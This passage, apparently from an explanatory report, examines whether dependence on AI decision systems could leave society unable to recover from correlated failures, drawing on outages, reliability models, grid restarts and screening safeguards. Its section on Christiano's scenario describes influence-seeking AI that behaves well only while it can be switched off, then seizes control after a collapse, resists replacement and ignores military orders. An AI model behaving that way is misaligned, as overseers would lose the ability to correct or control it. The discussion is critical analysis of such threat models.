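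The claim also fails at slower rates. Park and colleagues also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. If those rates are yearly, a society would take about 350 years to go from zero to half of full capability. But ten years of complete delegation would remove only about 4% of its capability, which would take more than a thousand years to fall to 1%.

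The model's assumption that learning depends on existing capability is partly right, since the 50 caseworkers would struggle to train 23 people each. But a society can also learn from manuals, retired staff and other countries, or by experiment, as the Fogbank engineers did when they relearned a lost process. A larger ε in the model represents these other ways of learning. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from 78 units to 28.

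The evidence for the forgetting rates is also weak. Apart from the school scores, Park and colleagues set each rate to match a single observed decline, so the match can't test the model. For medicine they used the Polish colonoscopy result, but the Norwegian trial would have given a rate close to zero. Another decline comes from students who did 17% worse in exams after studying with an AI chatbot. Those students were still learning the material, so they may have failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one.

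People who delegate one task to AI have time to get better at another, but in a version of the model with two skills, Park and colleagues found that this helps only while AI remains poor at the second skill.

### Institutions that returned to manual work

Hospitals have returned to manual work after cyberattacks. In May 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Ireland's public health service. Staff went back to pen and paper, and hospitals cancelled many appointments. But emergency departments stayed open while engineers restored the systems, which took about four months.

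The attack cut Irish doctors off from records, test results and communications, but they could still diagnose patients because they had been doing it every day. Their experience suggests that institutions can survive for months without their computers if their staff have kept making the decisions. It is much weaker evidence of how a hospital would cope if software had read nearly every scan for ten years.

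Michigan is closer to the benefits agency, because its officials twice took work back from an automated system that made judgements. In 2015 they brought people back into fraud decisions. During the pandemic Michigan's agency switched off its automated fraud detection, according to an audit described by The Washington Times (2023), and moved fraud investigators to processing new claims. Its other software kept running, so the service did not become fully manual.

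Money reached people quickly. By the state's own count, Michigan paid more than $26 billion to over 2.2 million workers in 2020, about 97% of those who might have been eligible. The agency achieved this partly by checking less. Its director had told staff not to look for fraud or question applicants who said they had been self-employed.

The postponed checks created a second backlog. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news outlet run by a think tank, reports that by December 2022 the agency had closed nearly all of 300,000 fraud referrals after manual review. The article says about 800,000 fraud investigations were still open, although its other figures imply fewer than 600,000. By January 2023 the state was approaching a three-year limit on reclaiming some of the money it had overpaid.

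## Would many systems fail at once?

The benefits agency might not need to hire 950 caseworkers if other agencies could lend it some. Suppose five similar agencies each keep 240 spare caseworkers. If one agency's software stops, the five have 1,200 people between them to fill its 950 empty posts. If all five systems stop in the same week, those 1,200 people have to fill 4,750 posts, and about three-quarters stay empty. The argument's fifth premise begins with the claim that many systems do fail together.

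### Common causes and propagation

A *common cause* is a single weakness that makes several systems fail, such as a flawed update that all of them install. In *propagation*, one system's failure causes another to fail, as when customers of a failed service switch to another and overload it.

If five services each have a 2% chance of failing in any year, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. But if a tenth of each service's failures come from a cause that stops all five, that cause occurs in 0.2% of years. Each service still fails in 2% of years, but all five now fail together about once in 500 years, roughly 600,000 times as often as when their failures are independent.

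Reliability engineers call the shared fraction β. If p is each service's yearly chance of failure and n is the number of services, then

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The second term is tiny here, so nearly all the risk comes from βp.

| Share of failures with a common cause | How often all five fail in the same year |
|---|---|
| None | Once in about 300 million years |
| 1% | Once in 5,000 years |
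| 10% | Once in 500 years |
| 50% | Once in 100 years |

Adding a sixth service would hardly help, because the shared cause would stop that one too. The table also understates the difference, because its top row counts every year in which all five fail, even if they fail months apart. If each failure lasted a week, all five would be down at the same moment in fewer than one in a million of those years, whereas a common cause can stop them all within an hour. The 10% is only an assumption, and nobody has measured the real share for AI decision systems.

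The risk that one service's failure spreads to the others depends on spare capacity. Suppose the five services divide their customers equally and each runs at 85% of capacity. If one fails and its customers move to the other four, each of those would need to run at 106% and would fail too. If they had been running at 75%, the load would rise to only 94%. In the worst case, where any failure spreads to all five, they would go down together about once in ten years. Spare capacity can prevent that, but it doesn't protect against a flawed update.

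OpenAI's incident reports include examples of both. On 23 July 2026, botched network maintenance at an infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and the interface that other companies' software uses (OpenAI, 2026). As service began to recover, the provider's automatic defence against floods of malicious traffic caused a second disruption. In another outage, OpenAI lost one copy of a database during maintenance. The remaining copies couldn't handle all the requests, and the resulting errors created more load.

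Failures also pass from suppliers to their customers. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), a fault at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025 led to more than 315,000 problem reports from American users. Nine days later, a fault at Microsoft's cloud service led to nearly 96,000.

### Algorithmic monoculture

When institutions use the same software, one fault can cause them all to fail. Researchers call this shared use *algorithmic monoculture*, a name taken from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. But shared software costs less, and when one customer finds a fault, the supplier can fix it for everyone.

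Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even if the software never breaks. In their model, two firms hire from the same applicants. Each firm can have its own staff rank the applicants or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then take turns, in random order, to hire the highest-ranked applicant who is still available. These invented scores for the quality of each hire illustrate the result:

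| Method | Firm A's hire | Firm B's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own staff | 70 | 70 |
| A uses the algorithm, B uses its staff | 73 | 68 |
| Both use the algorithm | 69 | 69 |

Using the algorithm raises a firm's result from 70 to 73 if the other firm doesn't use it, and from 68 to 69 if the other firm does. So both adopt it, and both end up with worse hires than before, at 69 instead of 70. When the firms share a ranking, the one that chooses second takes the next name on the list, whereas its own staff might have caught the list's mistakes.

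Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, however good the firms' staff are, there is an algorithm that each firm does better to adopt even though both end up worse off than if neither had. At some level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well by adopting it or by keeping its own staff. If it keeps its staff, it gets worse hires than it would against a rival that also relied on staff, because a more accurate rival takes better applicants. Adopting the algorithm leaves it no better off, so two firms with the algorithm are both worse off than two firms without it. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, adopting it becomes the better choice for each firm, but both remain worse off than if neither had adopted it.

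Benefits agencies don't compete for claimants, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but losing a second opinion can still matter. A job applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can try another, but if every employer uses the same ranking, they may all reject her for the same mistaken reason.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Buying AI systems from different companies may not prevent them from failing at once. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

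Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one very tempting wrong answer, which might fool people too. Whatever the cause, an institution that wants an independent check has a problem, because a second model may make the same errors as the first.

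The 60% doesn't measure how often two models get the same case wrong, which matters more for yes-or-no decisions because two wrong models always agree. Suppose the benefits agency's software gets 3% of its decisions wrong, or 2,850 a month, and a second model with the same error rate checks every claim. If the second model's mistakes are independent of the first's, it will miss about 86 of those errors. If it is wrong about half of those same claims, it will miss 1,425.

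Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones Kim and colleagues tested. Their finding about accurate models is a reason to suspect that the remaining mistakes still overlap, but confirming this would require new measurements.

Unrelated systems can also fail together if none of them were trained on data from a similar event. The recession in the earlier example would produce many false fraud flags at any agency whose software was trained on data from economically stable years, whoever built it. Because the common cause is an outside event, an agency can't remove it by changing suppliers.

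### The CrowdStrike failure

The clearest confirmed case of one cause making many systems fail comes from ordinary software. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program that monitors computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a flawed update that made Windows computers crash, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. Airlines, banks, hospitals and broadcasters lost the use of computers on the same day.

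CrowdStrike traced the crash to an update that made the program check a 21st piece of data when the program supplied only 20. Tests had missed this because earlier updates of the same kind accepted anything in the 21st position.

The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes. By then many computers couldn't stay on long enough to download a correction, and technicians had to repair them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its rivals recovered sooner. Delta's crew-assignment system had fallen behind and couldn't catch up, so a failure that began with a common cause then spread within the airline.

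The 1% figure makes the shared weakness look smaller than it was. Most home computers don't run CrowdStrike's program, but many large organisations do. Counting all computers, or all of a government's AI projects, is a poor way to find out how many essential services rely on the same supplier.

A bad update to a hosted AI model could also reach every customer at once, but without causing the kind of crash that alerted CrowdStrike's customers within minutes. Suppose it raised wrongful refusals from 3% to 6% at 40 agencies. Each agency might compare itself with the others, find the same refusal rate and conclude that its own software was fine.

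### The AI outages of 3 September 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. The times below are in Pacific time and come from the companies' incident records, as given in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). The causes come from company statements in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

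| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 9:55 | A routing error, from about 7:43 to 8:17 |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at once for 93 minutes. The overlap was about 34 minutes if OpenAI's routing error is the only ChatGPT problem counted. Some people also complained about Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Google's records had no matching incident.

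The Claude and Grok outages may well have had a common cause. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) notes that in May Anthropic contracted for all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. But if Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably ran on other machines, so a common fault would have had to be in something the two systems shared, such as a power supply or a network. Fifteen minutes after its first notice, Anthropic announced that it had identified the cause, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). It has not publicly connected the fault to Memphis.

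ChatGPT's outage is harder to connect to the other two. Some users suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which would be propagation. OpenAI did not mention such a surge in its explanation. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud failures that day, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro its services were working normally.

Coincidence is more plausible than it may seem, because AI services fail often. Ookla, which tracks internet outages, counts a "high-disruption" day when complaints exceed ten times a service's usual number. According to IEEE ComSoc, Claude had 39 such days in the first quarter of 2026 and ChatGPT had two. If those days were independent, both services would have one on the same date slightly less than once a quarter. Ookla's count doesn't include Grok, but if Grok had five such days a quarter, all three services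 would have one on the same date about once in five years. An overlap within the same hour would be rarer.

That rough estimate probably overstates how likely outages are to coincide by chance. The usual number of complaints is a median going back to January 2025, when Claude had far fewer users, so growth alone could push some later days over the threshold. On the other hand, the services may all be more likely to fail on American weekday mornings, when demand rises and engineers are making changes. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity had overlapping outages on a Tuesday morning in June 2024, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024).

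The September outages are therefore weak evidence that the leading AI services share a hidden weakness. They are better evidence that a customer's plan to switch from one service to another can fail, since three of the obvious choices were in trouble at once for at least half an hour. The spread of outages to customers is also well documented. For example, Duke University told its staff and students that OpenAI's outage had affected DukeGPT, the university's own AI service (Duke OIT, *AI*, 2026).

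Each of these outages lasted less than four hours. The benefits agency would hardly have noticed them, because its claimants can wait a month. An ambulance service that relied on one of these models to choose which calls to answer first could have exceeded its tolerable outage within minutes.

### The American outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, several large American organisations had serious computer failures. Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* reports these explanations:

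| Organisation | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email | A hidden defect that overwhelmed servers under certain loads |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Air traffic, halted nationwide | Too much data and instability after the installation of a new router |
| JPMorgan Chase | Banking services | An internal software bug |
| Apple | Unspecified services | An internal update |
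| National Security Agency | Classified internal network | Scheduled routine maintenance |

The hotel company Marriott had an outage too. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said the aviation agency's new AI tool played no role in the halt to flights, but four days later he said the root cause was still unclear. Nothing in the companies' explanations points to an AI decision system either.

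Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the failures were neither a cyberattack nor a coordinated action by another country. He attributed them to many institutions patching and upgrading old systems. If he is right, the outages had no common attacker, but they could still be related, because the institutions may have been patching for the same reason.

T. J. Marlin, who runs the technology company Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or AI tool. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, thought a common agent was very unlikely but couldn't rule one out.

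Whether six failures in a week are improbable depends on how often such failures normally happen. Suppose 500 American organisations are so large that an outage at any of them makes national news. If each has one such outage every three years, about one week in ten will include six or more by chance. If each has one every ten years, a week like that will happen only about once in 40 years. Marlin could be right, but he would need to know the normal rate to show it.

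Some evidence on that rate comes from Rob Karas, an official at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He told a conference on 18 November that his team had compared the previous week's network outages with those of the preceding 52 weeks (MeriTalk, 2026). He said they were "up a little bit", but not significantly. This makes a general wave of failures unlikely. The comparison is a weaker test of whether the six large outages had a common cause, because six extra outages would barely change a count that includes many small ones.

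Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested how AI could produce such a cluster without anyone's AI breaking down. He said that AI can now find security flaws in enormous numbers of systems very quickly, and that organisations then have to fix them immediately, often all at once. His explanation is compatible with Clayton's, and it would mean that the failures shared a cause, the discovery of the flaws, even if each organisation's computers failed in a different way.

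Suppose 1,000 organisations each install 20 patches a year, and each patch has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outage. Patching then causes about 20 outages a year, or roughly one every two and a half weeks. If newly discovered flaws force every organisation to install ten of those patches in one week, that week will have about ten outages. If rushing doubles the risk from each patch, there will be about 20.

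The published explanations only partly support Warner's idea. Apple's update and the aviation agency's router change both altered working systems, but neither organisation called its change an urgent security fix, and the National Security Agency described its maintenance as routine. Investigators could test the idea by checking which systems had received emergency patches in the days before they failed, and how often similar patches had caused no trouble elsewhere.

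Organisations can't safely avoid the problem by patching more slowly. Google warned that same week that attackers were using AI to scan software updates, work out which flaw each one fixed and build an attack to exploit that flaw. An organisation that waits a month to test a patch may spend that month exposed to an attack that the patch made easier to design.

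## Could a society fail to recover?

Delta took five days to recover from the CrowdStrike failure, and the AI services that went down on 3 September 2026 were back within four hours. The rest of the fifth premise is that recovery from a joint failure could take longer than society can bear. A few writers argue that society might never recover.

### Christiano's scenario

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a future in which AI systems run companies, enforce laws and advise governments. They mostly do this well, so people hand them more of the work. Eventually society reaches a point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure".

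Then a local shock occurs, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail because conditions no longer resemble their training data. Their errors make the shock worse, which pushes other systems further from their training conditions until they fail too. Frightened people cause more failures, since human institutions also work badly in conditions they weren't built for.

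Suppose a flood closes a large port. Freight software that has never handled such a closure sends thousands of lorries to two smaller ports and jams the roads around them. Pharmacies' ordering software treats the late deliveries as a surge in demand and triples its orders. The wholesalers run short, and their software, which has learned to favour the biggest customers, stops supplying small hospitals. A patient 300 miles from the flood then goes without medicine, although no single program made a very large mistake.

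Christiano doubts that society would get a useful warning. Precautions are expensive, so governments may wait for a clear sign of danger before paying for them. But if engineers are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized failures before a large one.

Christiano has also explained why people might not be able to reverse course earlier. Today, someone who deploys an AI system often has to understand it and the work it will do. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he expects AI to take over that job as well. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once society has delegated most of its work to systems more powerful than people, it has no other way to get the work done, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to take the work back.

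### Error and influence-seeking

A society depends on AI systems, as defined here, when it has no other way to do the work, and ordinary cost-cutting can bring this about. Systems that stop people from taking the work back would have to be pursuing aims of their own. *What failure looks like* describes a scenario that combines these two ideas, but the evidence for one is very different from the evidence for the other.

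Christiano argues that training could produce *influence-seeking* AI systems. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that aimed to gain influence would also score well, because doing its job well would help it get trusted with a bigger one. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it "very plausible" that it would do so by default.

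An influence-seeking AI system would behave well as long as bad behaviour would get it switched off. It would lose that reason to behave well once society could no longer recover from AI systems failing together.

| Stage | If AI systems only make errors | If some also seek influence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | An outside shock creates unfamiliar conditions | Some systems also stop cooperating because society is vulnerable |
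| Spread | Each failure makes conditions stranger for other systems | Some systems also use the confusion to gain control |
| Aftermath | People face broken software and can try to rebuild | People face working systems that resist being replaced |

Errors alone could cause a very large disaster, and there is good evidence for several of the steps that would lead to one, including failures under distribution shift. But Christiano relies on influence-seeking by AI systems to explain why people couldn't recover afterwards. He says the key difference between his scenario and a normal accident is that powerful systems are left behind. An explanation based on errors alone needs another reason why people couldn't recover.

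Another objection to the influence-seeking part of Christiano's scenario is that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse, since they need electricity, spare parts and probably people to maintain them. They might therefore work hard to prevent one. The scenario requires them to expect to be in a stronger position after the disaster than before it, which seems more likely if they could already run power stations and factories without human help.

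In another version, there is no visible destruction, but generals give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignore it. In the comments on *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, complained that readers had missed how the story ends, with AI in control of armed force. Christiano agreed that he had understated this, but also wrote that his median expectation was that people would make AI do what its operators intend well enough to avoid catastrophe.

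### Collapse without hostile AI

Other writers have described ways civilisation could fail even if no AI seeks influence. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of global catastrophic risks connected with artificial intelligence*, list several dozen scenarios. In some of the later ones, a very advanced AI halts after civilisation has come to rely on it. The cause might be a technical fault, or a goal that stops making sense when the AI learns more about the world.

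A halt would at least be easy to notice, unlike a system that makes bad decisions undetected for months. But it could threaten everyone only if nearly everything ran on one AI, or on several similar enough to halt together, and nobody had kept a working fallback. Both conditions hold in Forster's story.

David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that some technologies would, by default, devastate any civilisation that developed them. Manheim argues that complexity can itself be a danger, and that growing fragility might even be inevitable. Competition is one possible reason. A hospital that keeps three days' worth of medicine instead of thirty saves money in every year without a crisis. This is a sensible decision for each hospital, but if they all make it, the country has 27 fewer days to repair its supply system if deliveries stop.

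Complexity can also make societies safer. A country that trades with forty others can import grain after a bad harvest that might starve an isolated one. It is hard to test in advance whether fragility or resilience is growing faster, because a society can have stable years in either case.

### Repair against shrinking stocks

After a widespread failure, people live on what is already in store while engineers try to restore the services that refill it. Recovery is therefore a race. For each essential good,

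days until it runs out = days in store / (use − new supply)

where use and new supply are both fractions of normal daily use. These invented figures are for a region that has lost its power and most of its transport:

| Good | Days of normal use in store | Use during the emergency | New supply | Days until it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 10 | 70% | 30% | 25 |
| Diesel | 6 | 140% | 20% | 5 |
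| Insulin | 30 | 100% | 0% | 30 |

Diesel use rises because hospitals and phone masts switch to generators. Rationing can stretch food supplies, but a person with diabetes can't get by on half their insulin until more arrives.

Even if repairs should take 12 days and food should last for 25, the region could run out of food before the repairs are finished. Repair crews and food lorries need diesel, which runs out after five days. If the crews then work at half speed, their remaining seven days of work take 14, so they finish on day 19. Food deliveries also stop after day five, and the food left in store runs out on day 16.

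The region could have avoided this by cutting diesel use to 70% of normal on the first day. The diesel would then have lasted 12 days, just long enough for the repairs. So the outcome depends heavily on who gets fuel in the first few days, when officials know least about what has happened. If software normally allocates the fuel, it may keep supplying the usual customers.

An outside supplier could also rescue the region, for example by sending ten tankers of diesel. The chance of simultaneous failure matters so much because neighbours with the same problem have no diesel to spare.

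Even if the region loses the race and many people die, the survivors may still plant crops, repair the grid and accept help the following year.

### Restarting a dead power grid

Some repairs need the very services that have failed. Electricity grids are the classic example, because most large power stations need electricity to start. It runs their pumps, fans and control systems. After a total blackout, operators carry out a *black start*:

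1. A station that can start alone, often a hydroelectric plant with a battery or a small diesel generator, begins producing power.
2. Operators send that power along a line to a larger station, which uses it to run its own pumps and fans.
3. They reconnect customers a few districts at a time. Supply and demand have to stay closely matched, and if too many customers come back at once, the restarted stations can shut down again.
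4. Several areas restart separately in this way, and operators then match their electrical rhythms before joining them.

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power shortly after midday. Operators used hydroelectric plants and connections to France and Morocco to restore Spain's high-voltage network by about four the next morning. This is strong evidence that a modern country can restart its grid, though weaker evidence about a blackout that also affects neighbouring countries.

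Delays can make the recovery work itself take longer. Suppose a grid loses remote control, so 12 crews have to visit 60 substations and operate the switches on site. Each visit takes four hours, so together the crews complete three an hour. The switches run on batteries that last 12 hours. After that, each visit takes eight hours because the crew has to bring a generator.

Crews who start immediately complete 36 substations before the batteries die and the last 24 in another 16 hours, finishing 28 hours after the blackout. If failed phones delay their start by six hours, they complete only 18 before the batteries die and finish 40 hours after the blackout. The six-hour delay postpones completion by 12 hours, but would postpone it by only six if the batteries lasted 26 hours.

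In their October 2026 analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki describe a general pattern in which a communications failure slows repairs, which prolongs the failure. They add that a society can still have all its equipment and experts but be unable to get them where they are needed. They cite a model by Buldyrev and colleagues (2010) in which networks that rely on each other are more vulnerable than they would be alone, but caution that applying it to real infrastructure requires evidence about the actual connections.

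AI can add another dependency to the circle. In one hypothetical case, a control room relies on an AI decision system to choose which districts to reconnect. The system runs in a data centre that has switched to diesel generators. Another program schedules the diesel deliveries and needs the phone network, which needs electricity from the grid that the control room is trying to restart.

One system that can start without the others is enough to break the circular dependency, as long as it keeps running until the next system works. It could be a hydroelectric plant with a battery and staff who have rehearsed the restart on paper, or a copy of the AI on a computer inside the control room. A power cut doesn't erase a model, so the AI is as capable as before when the electricity returns.

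The restored AI might still give bad advice. After a long blackout, heaters and refrigerators switch on together, so a district can briefly draw twice its normal power or more. A system trained only on ordinary days might forecast 10 megawatts for a district that draws 20, and that error could make a newly restarted grid collapse again. Engineers know about this effect and can include it in training simulations, but few countries have had enough total blackouts to learn what else to include.

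### When is a failure permanent?

Sienicki and Sienicki take the risk of catastrophe seriously but argue that even widespread infrastructure failure doesn't by itself show that the damage would be permanent. They distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse that destroys the ability to rebuild, and a lasting loss of people's influence over their future. Anyone who predicts one of these has to explain why people could never recover, not just why recovery would be slow. A society still in ruins after 20 years might recover in the next 50. It wouldn't have to restore today's institutions, only regain what it needed for a viable future.

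They separate the chance of a disaster from the chance of surviving it:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is any of the three permanent outcomes. C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helped to cause, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if C happens. The last term covers permanent outcomes that occur without such a catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human influence.

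Sienicki and Sienicki don't put numbers into the formula, so the ones here are invented. If the catastrophe has a 2% chance and Q is 95%, the first part of the sum is 0.1%. If Q is 50%, it is 1%. Two people can therefore agree on how likely AI is to cause a disaster and still differ tenfold on the risk of permanent collapse from it.

Their argument assumes that some of what people need to recover would survive. Populations live far apart, depend on infrastructure to different degrees and can adapt. Europe's recovery from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its people, offers some support. But most of the survivors knew how to farm, whereas only a few per cent of workers in a rich country do today. The loss of skills discussed earlier would lower Q, but it would bring Q close to zero only if the skills were missing nearly everywhere, including from books.

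Either answer is also hard to prove. Nobody has seen a worldwide industrial society collapse, so there is no direct evidence about whether one could recover.

### Slow adoption and ordinary resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, rather than within a few years, because organisations have to redesign their work, train people and satisfy regulators before they can use a new technology well. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb failures whose exact form nobody can predict.

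Their view assumes that institutions will stay cautious as AI gets better and cheaper, and that failures will be small and visible enough to learn from. The American inventory fits the first assumption fairly well, since most of its entries were pilots or projects still in preparation. The agriculture official's statement that staff cuts made human review "untenable" fits it less well. Christiano's worry about missing warnings directly challenges the second assumption.

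Slow adoption can also lead to dependence. American states relied on COBOL for decades, and the slowness was part of the problem because it gave a generation of programmers time to retire. If hospitals took 30 years to hand the reading of scans to AI, they would have plenty of time to build a fallback, but also enough time to lose every doctor who had learned to read scans without AI. The outcome depends on whether anyone funds the fallback while nothing is going wrong.

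### Could AI make institutions harder to destroy?

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI would make it technically possible to build institutions that last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, which is almost the opposite conclusion from the collapse scenarios.

Such an institution would store copies of its AI systems, records and resources in many places, so only a worldwide event could stop it from rebuilding. It could also have energy sources that don't need sunlight, in case a disaster blocked the sun.

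The institution would handle unfamiliar situations by starting up a stored copy of an AI in its original state. Years of experience couldn't have changed this copy's goals, and it would learn only what it needed to judge the case. The institution could brief several copies differently and have them discuss the answer, or ask many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds and take a majority vote.

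Voting works very well against random mistakes. If each of nine copies has an independent 10% chance of being wrong on a yes-or-no question, the majority will be wrong only about once in 1,100 cases. But suppose half of each copy's mistakes come from a gap in the training data that all nine share. They will all be wrong together in 5% of cases, and adding more copies won't lower that rate.

Finnveden and colleagues propose having AI systems vote as a safeguard against effectively random changes in their goals, but recognise that some situations might make the systems behave badly in a systematic way. They expect engineers could usually find the reason and correct the design. A cautious institution could also keep its AI away from such situations, though it would make some poor decisions as a result. This is harder for a benefits office or a grid operator, which can't choose when a recession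 or a storm arrives.

Finnveden and colleagues assume that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and that people have learned how to make it pursue the goals they intend. Their claim about millions of years also requires most of the world's economic and military powers to agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. Today's benefits software meets none of these conditions. Finnveden and colleagues describe what would be possible and don't claim that it is likely.

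Some of their methods could still help ordinary institutions much sooner. An agency could, for example, keep a tested copy of its software in another country and return to it after a bad update. Such measures would make failures rarer and repairs quicker, but they wouldn't give the agency a fallback.

Whether durability is good also depends on the institution that has it. Finnveden and colleagues warn that a very stable institution with badly chosen values could itself be an existential risk. A society under such an institution might be unable to change its government even if it never suffered a blackout.

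### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts for a *Delphi study*, in which participants give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, the experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, both for a world that adds no new precautions and for one that takes practical, cost-effective ones.

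"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Without new precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing such harm. These four bear on the argument about collapse:

| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
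| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive pressure to deploy AI | 16.6% | 7% |

The category closest to dependence, "overreliance and unsafe use", ranked only 20th of 24 by severity, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may worry more about risks outside their own field, or about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well. The experts gave every risk on the list, including overreliance, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with practical precautions. They also considered health care highly vulnerable to overreliance.

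A large economy can recover from a $100 billion loss, so these figures are not estimates of permanent collapse. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 800 million people by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%.

The experts may also be more worried than the rest of their profession. Some nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Overreliance's rank among the 24 risks is probably more informative than the percentages, since a general tendency to overstate danger would raise the estimates for all of them.

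## Which safeguards have been proposed, and do they work?

The experts in the Delphi study expected practical precautions to cut the four risks listed above by about 40% to 60%. Some safeguards proposed for AI decision systems make wrong decisions less likely. Others shorten recovery time, and only those can reduce an institution's dependence on the systems.

### Passing doubtful cases to people

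In *selective prediction*, software answers the cases it is likely to get right and passes the rest to a person. Engineers measure the share of cases it answers and the error rate on those cases. Answering fewer cases usually lowers the error rate.

Breast cancer screening provides good evidence that accuracy can improve when software decides only the cases it is confident about and a person decides the rest. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this arrangement on past German scans. At two screening sites that were new to the software, the software alone was less accurate than a single radiologist. It found 84.6% of the cancers that the screening programme had detected and correctly cleared 91.3% of healthy women, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the radiologist. Dividing the scans between them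 improved on the radiologist's results by 2.6 and 1.0 percentage points.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 460,000 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI software, compared with 5.7 without it, and didn't call more women back for tests. The software labelled 57% of scans normal. It also displayed a warning when a radiologist passed a scan it had rated highly suspicious, and 204 women were diagnosed with cancer after a radiologist accepted such a warning. But radiologists found 20 cancers in scans that the software had labelled normal.

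Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the first study and employed some of the researchers in both. The second was observational, since radiologists chose when to use the software, and they could overrule it on every scan. Neither study tested a sudden change like a pandemic. Another drawback, in the long term, is that radiologists will see few normal scans if the software takes over the easy ones, much as the benefits agency's new caseworkers see few ordinary claims.

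### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

To decide which cases to pass on, an agency needs a trustworthy measure of doubt. *Conformal prediction* provides one by turning a single answer into a range. Suppose the benefits software estimates how much each claimant should receive per month:

1. Engineers set aside n past claims that the software did not learn from and for which they have the right answers.
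2. They measure how far off the software's estimate is for each claim.
3. They rank these errors from smallest to largest and pick the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this error q.
4. For each new claim, the software reports its estimate plus or minus q.

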